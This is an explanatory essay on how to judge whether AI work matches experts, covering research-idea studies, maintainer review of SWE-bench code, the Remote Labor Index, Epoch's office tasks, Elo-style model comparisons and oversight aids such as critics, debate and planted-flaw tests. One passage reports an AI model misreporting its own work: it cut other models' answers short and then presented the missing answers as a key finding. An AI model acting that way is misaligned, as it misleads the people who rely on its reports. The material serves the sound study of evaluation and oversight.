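One study compared graders' first verdicts on research ideas with later outcomes. In 2024, a team at Stanford had researchers rate ideas for projects in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The raters didn't know which were which, and they judged the AI's ideas more novel.

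In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether good research ideas lead to good research by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 24 from the AI and 19 from humans. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from among them. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

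The table compares average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the projects.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is good evidence that the AI's early lead disappeared. The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is much weaker. The final differences are significant for most measures if every review is treated as independent, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent.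 When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

These scores convert roughly into win rates. If individual scores were as spread out before the projects as afterwards, an AI idea would have received a higher overall score than a human idea about 64% of the time when the written ideas were graded, and about 39% of the time after the projects.

The AI's ideas don't seem to have done worse because people carried them out badly. Those people spent less time than the people carrying out the experts' ideas, 94 hours on average against 113, but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for how closely they had followed the original idea. The researchers also allowed changes only to details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset, and not to the proposed method. They assigned the ideas at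 random rather than picking the highest-rated ones, so the result doesn't come from selecting ideas whose first ratings were high by chance.

Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, while raters of the proposals had to guess whether the methods would work. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and for the AI's ideas the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative.

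The way the agent chose its ideas may have made the problem worse. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Because none of these steps involved running an experiment, the process could easily favor ideas that sound promising over ideas that work, as training for approval can.

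Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. Its finding about the raters may hold for longer, since they were experts in the field. The finding applies most directly to deliverables that are plans, such as a nurse's care plan or the advice to the pension fund about its holding.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects offer a more routine check on usefulness, because their maintainers decide whether to accept, or "merge", each proposed change. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI coding, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and uses a program, rather than the maintainers, to check whether the agent's code passes the project's tests.

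*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined whether maintainers would have merged the same code ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI contributions. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests.

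That figure already allows for maintainers being inconsistent or unusually strict. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that METR slipped human-written changes of known quality into the review to establish a normal standard. Suppose maintainers had approved 70% of those human changes and 35% of the AI's. Taking the human rate as the best that anyone could do would give the AI a score of 50%, not 35%. (The 70% and 35% are invented.)

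Maintainers rejected code because it was poorly written, broke something else in the project or failed to do its main job, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. This code had passed automatic tests because the tests didn't cover everything that maintainers cared about. Persuasion doesn't explain the passes, since confident comments and a neat layout don't affect the results of automatic tests.

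Tests can also reject usable code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, which makes the tests too strict for a different but equally good solution.

The agents in METR's study also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as human developers usually do. Maintainers might have merged many of the rejected contributions after a couple of small corrections, and METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents could do.

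The study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and coding scores have risen a great deal since. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, another test based on open-source projects. METR's figure of one half is probably too low for a model this much better, but the 99.4% score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 99% of its code.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

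The Remote Labor Index is closer to GDPval because it covers many kinds of work and uses human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and include architectural plans, product designs, animated videos, sound effects and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's deliverable. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project and a median price of $200.

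Three evaluators judge whether the AI's deliverable satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The standard combines fitness for use, judged by whether a client would accept the work, with a comparison to the professional's deliverable, so an AI could fail with work that a client would have taken if nothing better had been available.

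The first results from the *Remote Labor Index* appeared in October 2025, a month after GDPval's. The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, whereas the best model in GDPval had won or tied nearly half of its comparisons. Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests.

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.50% |
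| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

If the rates cover all 240 projects, GPT-5 completed four of them and GPT-5.2 completed six. AI's results on the Remote Labor Index barely changed during a period when its GDPval results went from well behind the experts to apparently ahead of them.

Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%. By October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. The best rate is now more than eight times what it was a year earlier, but it is still only about one project in five.

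Some of this increase comes from how the testers run the models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 or $150, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client might and sent it back for revision. Training on the test is a smaller worry than with GDPval, because the testers have published only 10 of the projects.

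Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, compared with GDPval's 71%. But two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators recognized the few successes, though it will be stronger evidence if it stays that high as automation rates rise.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI turned its researcher's experiment into a regular test, using tasks from its own office. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

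Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) states that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Planning the next experiment around that finding would have wasted money, though a grader who read only the write-up might have found it interesting.

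The next round, in November, gave the same result for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models share first place in Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models that look equal on benchmarks can therefore need very different amounts of correction at work.

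Scores like these don't measure how close a model is to producing finished work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and an AI has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. That figure rises to 36% if the chance per criterion is 95%, and to 82% if it is 99%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same deliverables, so the true figures would be higher. Even so, a model could improve for a long time while finishing almost no tasks to standard, then start finishing most of them within a release or two.

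The result that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them is sensible for a test meant to track what AI can't yet do, but it means the test will always make AI look unready. Epoch is also one small research organization with a house style and high standards, and many employers would accept work that it sends back.

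### Growth in business use

Paying customers' use of AI is also some evidence of its quality. In December 2026, OpenAI's economists compared the growth in business departments' use of OpenAI's most advanced models with GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval in the kinds of work those departments do. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

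The relationship is positive, as Brand and Burnham expected in February when they said progress on such tests would go along with real usefulness. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. OpenAI suggests that benchmarks may help to forecast use, but notes that they leave out other influences on it.

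Use would be weak evidence of quality even if the correlation were much higher. A department may use a model more because the company bought more licenses or its staff like new tools. OpenAI measured growth in the share of messages sent to its most advanced models, which reflects a choice among OpenAI models rather than between AI and a human expert. Poor work can even increase the number of requests, since an analyst may have to ask five times to get a usable chart.

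Users can miss the same errors as graders. A manager who doesn't know about the rent-free periods will think a summary based on advertised rents is good, and will probably ask the AI for another one next quarter. Users' approval can mislead, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Stronger evidence would come from records of what people did with the work, such as whether they sent it out unchanged, corrected it or threw it away.

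### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5 has the largest gap, scoring 38.8% on GDPval and 1.67% on the other test within a few weeks. Little of that gap is due to graders being asked a stricter question, because both tests compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's and count a tie in the AI's favor. If all of GPT-5's wins and ties in GDPval were usable, along with the roughly seven in ten losing deliverables that other experts found acceptable or better, about 82% of its GDPval work was good enough.

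The main reason is therefore probably the difference in tasks. GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects ask for videos, 3D models or audio, and the early failures on them were often easy for a grader to spot. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, some of it "child-like", and incomplete deliverables in 35.7%. Others contained corrupt or empty files.

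The freelance projects also take people longer, but length doesn't seem to explain their difficulty. Win rates in GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals more hours. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

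Making every GDPval task harder by the same amount would not reproduce the index's results either. If that were the only difference, the improvement that raised OpenAI's models from 38.8% to 84.9% on GDPval should have raised them from 1.67% to about 13% on the index under the Bradley–Terry model, or 21% under Thurstone's, but they reached 6.25%. OpenAI's work on spreadsheets and presentations may have done little for animation and architecture, or GDPval scores may have risen faster than the quality of the work. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the two sets of scores.

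Stricter standards explain more of Epoch's result than of the others, because work that meets four-fifths of the criteria still fails Epoch's test. METR adjusted for strictness by having the same maintainers review human code. In the study of research ideas, harsher reviewers should have lowered the scores of both human and AI ideas, but the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed.

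Missing context probably explains some of the failures in METR's and Epoch's tests. Maintainers know their project's conventions, many of which aren't in the problem description. OpenAI notes that these descriptions often come out of long exchanges between the people involved. Epoch's tasks likewise require a model to find out things that an employee would already know. An AI that lacks context may need only a few comments to make its work usable, so the rejection rates could greatly overstate what these failures would cost an employer. This explanation fits the Remote Labor Index poorly, since it uses projects that a freelancer could complete from the brief and files alone.

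That leaves the possibility that the first verdict was wrong. The research ideas are the clearest case, because experts preferred the AI's proposals at first but no longer did once the experiments had been run. In a different kind of case, from the freelance projects, a brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been impressed, but the client would have discovered the problem on opening the model to move the sink.

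Model graders seem especially likely to make this mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold to match human evaluators on four earlier agents, with a pass rate of about 3%. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The newer models' work had improved, but the grader greatly overstated how much improvement a client would notice.

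GDPval's human graders in 2025 would probably have caught more than this model grader did. But if OpenAI used a model grader for any of the 2026 scores, the same grader could have scored GPT-5's work accurately and GPT-5.5's work too high.

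## Measuring beyond the human reference

When an AI wins nearly every comparison with an expert, testers can give it a stronger opponent or harder tasks. Either change leaves room for higher scores. But a higher score means better work only if the graders can recognize better work, so testers can also try to improve the grading.

### Comparing AI models with one another

The easiest stronger opponent to find is another AI model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has models do GDPval's 220 public tasks as agents, with web browsing and a command line. AI graders compare two models' deliverables for the same task without knowing which models made them, and the benchmark fits Elo ratings to their verdicts.

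The verdicts determine only the gaps between ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predicted win rates, so the testers have to fix one rating. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 and began using a rotating panel of leading models as graders. Claude Fable 5 led with 1818, and GPT-5.5 had 1531. The current version instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time.

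This scale has no maximum. A new model that beat Claude Opus 5.5 in 90% of comparisons would be rated about 2248, and its successor could be rated higher.

### When the gaps add up

Suppose model A beats the expert 90% of the time and model B beats A 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply. Each win rate is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, so B's odds against the expert are 81 to 1, a win rate of 98.8%. Each step is worth about 382 Elo points, which puts B about 763 points above the expert. Thurstone's model adds two gaps of 1.81 standard deviations and predicts a win rate of 99.5%.

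If the gaps add up, comparing B with A and A with the expert is more precise than comparing B with the expert directly. With 220 independent verdicts for each comparison, the margin of error on the 763-point gap is about 108 points either way. In a direct comparison on 220 tasks, B would lose only two or three times, and the margin would be about twice as wide.

But the gaps may not add up, even if the graders never make a mistake. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and A beats the expert on all but 10, which depend on local planning law. B's answers to those 10 are better than A's but no more accurate on planning law, so they also lose to the expert's. On 10 other tasks, B makes a careless mistake and loses to both A and the expert. B beats both on the remaining 80. B therefore beats A on 90 tasks but the expert on only 80, while A beats the expert on 90. The ratings would put B far above A, although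 B does worse against the expert.

For the gaps to add up, whatever makes B better than A must help B just as much against the expert, and the graders must apply the same standards at every step. Chance errors accumulate slowly. After ten steps like these, the margin of error would be about 240 points on a total of 3,800. A steady bias accumulates much faster. If each new model gained 40 points only because its reports were a little longer, ten generations would add 400 points without any improvement in the work.

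Some published figures allow a rough check. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, gives ratings from July 2026 on an older version of the scale. The table compares these ratings with the gaps implied by OpenAI's win-or-tie rates against human experts.

| Models | Gap implied by results against experts | Gap in GDPval-AA ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 259 | 946 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 379 | 475 |

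Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they produce different distances between them, especially for GPT-4o. That model may have been a poor agent. It used about 1,200 tokens per task, the fewest of any model in the current version, so it probably did little work on some deliverables.

GPT-5.5's 531-point lead over human performance in June implies that it would beat experts about 95% of the time, whereas OpenAI reported that it won or tied 84.9% of the time. The two tests gave the model different tools, which could explain some of the difference. AI graders may also rate AI work higher than human experts would. If they all do, the human rating will be too low, although the gaps between models could still be right.

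Ratings also change as new models enter. According to the wiki, Claude Fable 5 had fallen from 1818 to about 1756 by July, on the same scale. The article also says Artificial Analysis converted the ratings for its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The ratings had no upper limit, but any rating of 2500 or more would have earned the same full score.

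The top three models on the current version of GDPval-AA are within 10 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 26 points. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time. The models may be equally good at these tasks, the tasks may leave little room to do better, or the graders may be unable to see the differences. Other tests do separate the models. On the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, though Kimi is third on GDPval-AA, 10 points behind the leader. That version of the Index no longer includes GDPval-AA.

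Rating AI models against one another removes the ceiling on the score. The remaining limit is the graders' ability to tell one excellent deliverable from another.

### Experts who use AI

Testers can also raise the standard by letting the human expert use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* compared the work of GLM 5.2, an AI model, with two sets of references for the same GDPval tasks, one by unaided experts and one by experts using AI. The experts using AI took about 23% less time on average. GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work.

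Suppose a model's win rate fell from 60% against unaided experts to 30% against experts with AI. Under Thurstone's Case V, the new reference would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the old one. A model that scored 85% against unaided experts would then score about 60% against experts with AI, which leaves much more room to measure improvement.

This comparison is also closer to a choice many employers face, because their staff already use AI. GLM 5.2 succeeded less often against the assisted experts, and each success replaced less of an expert's time. Half as many successes, each worth 77% as much, would reduce the value of its work by about 62%. *Joules-to-GDP* measured value per unit of energy, after subtracting the cost of running the model, and found that it fell by 70%. But on the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted expert, it finished about 84% faster.

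The quality gap is less certain, because an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the grading. If it gave AI-assisted writing higher grades for its style, it overrated the second set of references. The AI-assisted reference also depends on which AI the experts used, and it will become easier to beat as newer models arrive. The researchers use the unaided experts' work as their main reference partly because it doesn't depend on a particular assistant.

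Updating the assistant each year would keep the standard high for as long as the experts improved on its work. If they began passing on the AI's deliverable unchanged, the test would compare the AI's work with itself, and every comparison should end in a tie, however good the AI had become. A score near parity would then show that the experts no longer added anything, which an employer would want to know, but it couldn't show further progress by the AI.

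### Harder tasks with absolute scores

Using harder tasks is another way to leave room for scores to rise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx in November 2026 with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% when measured against each task's fixed requirements.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models earn back their high cost, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. They also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models, because OpenAI designed the tasks before AI agents were widely used.

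The first criticism is sound if the aim is to follow the most capable models, because another well-formatted property manager's report reveals little about a model that can help design chips. But GDPval is meant to compare AI with experts across the economy, and it needs the property manager's report because many people do that kind of work. Choosing fields where AI is expected to be most valuable would also make the test depend on a forecast that could be wrong.

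Top scores are already rising. Less than four weeks after the launch, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. If scores kept rising by about 7 points a month, the best model would reach 100% within a year. Progress is unlikely to be that steady, but even a very difficult test may not stay difficult for long.

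A test can also be too hard. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks at launch, so those tasks couldn't show which model was better in either field. Grading in these fields is all-or-nothing by default. Kan and colleagues switch to partial credit so that they can rank models that never finish a task.

Small differences in the overall scores are also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists launch scores of 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If each task were a single pass or fail, a score of 12% would have a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the order of the top models could easily be due to chance. Some models also lost points because their safety filters blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment, so their scores partly measure what their developers allow them to do.

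A test can be made harder without measuring anything new. Artificial Analysis made CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, harder by dropping 30 of its 70 questions, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the other 40. If it still solves the 30 dropped questions, it would score 84% on all 70. Dropping them widens the gaps between the leading models' scores, but a model that solved everything would score 100% on either version.

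New tasks raise the limit if they are harder than the old ones, but somebody has to know what a correct result looks like. Kan and colleagues write that a task current models solve less than 20% of the time takes real expertise to design, because it has to be hard for the right reasons. In some fields, a measurement can replace the task designer's knowledge. A simulation can show how much power a chip design would use, even if nobody on the test team could have produced the design. Such a test can keep measuring improvement beyond human ability until performance reaches a physical limit. A market summary has no comparable measurement, so it still needs a grader.

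### AI models as graders

Human grading takes so much time that most of these tests rely on AI models instead. GDPval's model grader agreed with human graders about 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was a kappa of about 0.31 between model and human and 0.41 between humans. If we again assume no ties, independent errors and a human error rate of 18%, the model grader was wrong about 25% of the time, so an AI that was always better than the experts would win only about 75% of comparisons.

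Agreement with humans is a poor target for a very good grader, though. Under the same assumptions, a grader that was never wrong would agree with a single human only 82% of the time, because the human would be wrong the other 18%. So if a model grader disagreed with humans more often than another human did, that could in principle be because the model was more accurate. Someone would have to check the disputed deliverables to find out.

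Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's own strong models, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to track its progress. One possible cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested language models as graders of news summaries. Models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from those of other models or people, and they scored their own higher even when human raters saw no difference in quality. The researchers then trained models to become better or worse at recognizing their own writing, and found that the better a model recognized its writing, the more it favored it. Removing names from the files therefore doesn't fully prevent bias in model graders, just as it doesn't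 in human ones.

Those were old models and short texts, but the problem persists. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test, current models chose their own output over better human work.

A panel of different models reduces the effect. Suppose two models are equally good, and a grader from one of the companies picks its own company's model 55% of the time. That would create a false gap of 35 Elo points. If two neutral graders join the panel and each grader decides a third of the comparisons, the gap falls to about 12 points. The panel can't remove a bias that all three graders share, such as favoring the structure that AI models tend to produce.

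Evidence that model graders are accurate often rests on very few human verdicts. In *Joules-to-GDP*, the main grader agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three model graders agreed exactly with one another 72–77% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were right, because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

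Changing the grader can also change the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores on the affected tests rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A small change like this matters little to someone choosing between models. But increases from several upgrades could add up and be mistaken for progress unless the testers regrade some of the older work with the new grader.

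### Helping graders see more

Detailed rubrics are the simplest aid. A tax specialist could use one to remind a less specialized grader to look for the date when Anna stops meeting the residence requirement. RAND, a US research organization, found that giving a model grader a single rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic model graders, on tasks that included essays and biology questions. The best version did as well as a small group of human non-experts. This result is useful for cheap grading, but it doesn't show that rubrics help anyone judge work at the top of a profession.

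Rubrics also miss faults their authors didn't anticipate. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test developed with Harvey, a legal AI company, and checks every deliverable against the source documents as well as the rubric. Work that meets every criterion but contains a significant invented fact gets no credit. This check would catch a persuasive summary that cited a nonexistent lease, but not one that left out an important point the rubric also omitted.

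Testers can also reduce the influence of polish by judging it separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, a private test based on projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of source files. The test uses rubrics and comparisons to assess whether a model completed the task, how good its analysis was and how well it presented the work. Graders could still mistake a confident analysis for a good one, but a neat layout should have less effect on how they judge the substance.

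An AI critic can find problems that no rubric lists. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested one in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert bugs into AI-written code and describe each bug as if they had just found it, then trained a model on the results to criticize code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's criticism to human criticism 63% of the time. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data, mostly not code, that human raters had marked as flawless.

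Imaginary problems matter more as the AI being tested gets better. Suppose a critic reduces the share of serious errors that graders miss from 42% to 8%, but also leads them to reject 10% of the AI's sound deliverables. The table shows how often the AI would win, depending on how often its work is actually better than the expert's.

| AI's work is truly better | Win rate without the critic | Win rate with the critic |
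|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 41% |
| 95% | 97% | 86% |

The critic brings the measured win rate close to the truth for the weaker AI but makes it less accurate for the stronger one, whose work contains few real errors to find and many sound deliverables to wrongly reject. Having the critic check the expert's work too would cancel out some of its false alarms, provided it raises them equally often on both sides.

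In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see quotations that the researchers' system had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

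Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training a model to win approval led people to accept more wrong answers. The results probably differ because the judges in a debate hear from someone with an incentive to expose a false claim. If one debater argued that rising advertised rents justify keeping the shares, the other could quote the note about rent-free periods.

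Later results were less impressive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better than judges who answered alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

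Debate therefore seems most useful when graders are wrong because they missed something in the files. It should help less with a close judgement about whether the pension fund should sell, since both debaters could make a good case and no quotation would settle it. These experiments also used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the judges had improved, but nobody has such answers for work that is better than any expert's.

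### A calibration test with planted flaws

Testers can measure how well graders tell better work from worse, with or without these aids, by making copies of a strong deliverable and planting one known flaw in each. They pair each copy with the original and mix these pairs in with ordinary comparisons so that graders don't hunt for planted errors. A few pairs of identical deliverables would show how often graders choose a winner when there is no difference.

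The size of a flaw needs a definition that doesn't depend on the graders. For the market summary, the size could be the amount specialists estimate the pension fund would lose by acting on the mistake. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Planted flaw | Cost to the fund | Graders who prefer the original |
|---|---|---|
| One vacancy rate slightly wrong | $1,000 | 52% |
| Prague's vacancy rate given as Warsaw's | $20,000 | 75% |
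| Rent-free periods left out | $200,000 | 55% |
| Recommendation that breaks the fund's rules | $500,000 | 95% |

The graders in this example catch the wrong vacancy rate fairly often but rarely notice the missing rent-free periods, which would cost the fund ten times as much. So the test has to vary the kind of flaw as well as its size. From these results, a tester would know that a model could start or stop accounting for rent-free periods with hardly any effect on its win rate. Repeating the test with a rubric, a critic or a debate would show whether the aid helped graders notice that omission.

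The test is feasible, but collecting 800 independent verdicts, 200 for each of four flaws, would take about five months of one person's time at the pace of GDPval's graders. Even then, the margin of error on the 55% would be about 7 points, so the graders might have been guessing. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than the mistakes AI models make, though testers could reduce this problem by copying flaws that specialists had found in earlier AI deliverables.

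A more basic limit is that designers can plant only flaws they understand. To take the rent-free periods out of a summary, they have to know that those periods matter. If an AI noticed something about the office market that no analyst had thought of, the designers couldn't remove that insight from a copy, because their original wouldn't contain it. The test can therefore show where graders begin to fail on known differences, but graders who pass every part of it might still not recognize the AI's summary as better.

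Testers can extend the range somewhat by having the best specialists in a field prepare the pairs and ordinary professionals grade them. This would show whether graders can recognize work well above their own level, up to the level of the specialists. Testers could go further with old cases. For example, they could give graders two market summaries from a few years ago and see whether the graders prefer the one that was right about what happened next, even if no specialist at the time could have written it. The graders would have to not know how the market had turned out, and the test would need many cases because a forecast can be right by luck. To include forecasts by current AI models, testers would have to wait for the outcomes, and by then newer models would probably have replaced the ones being tested.
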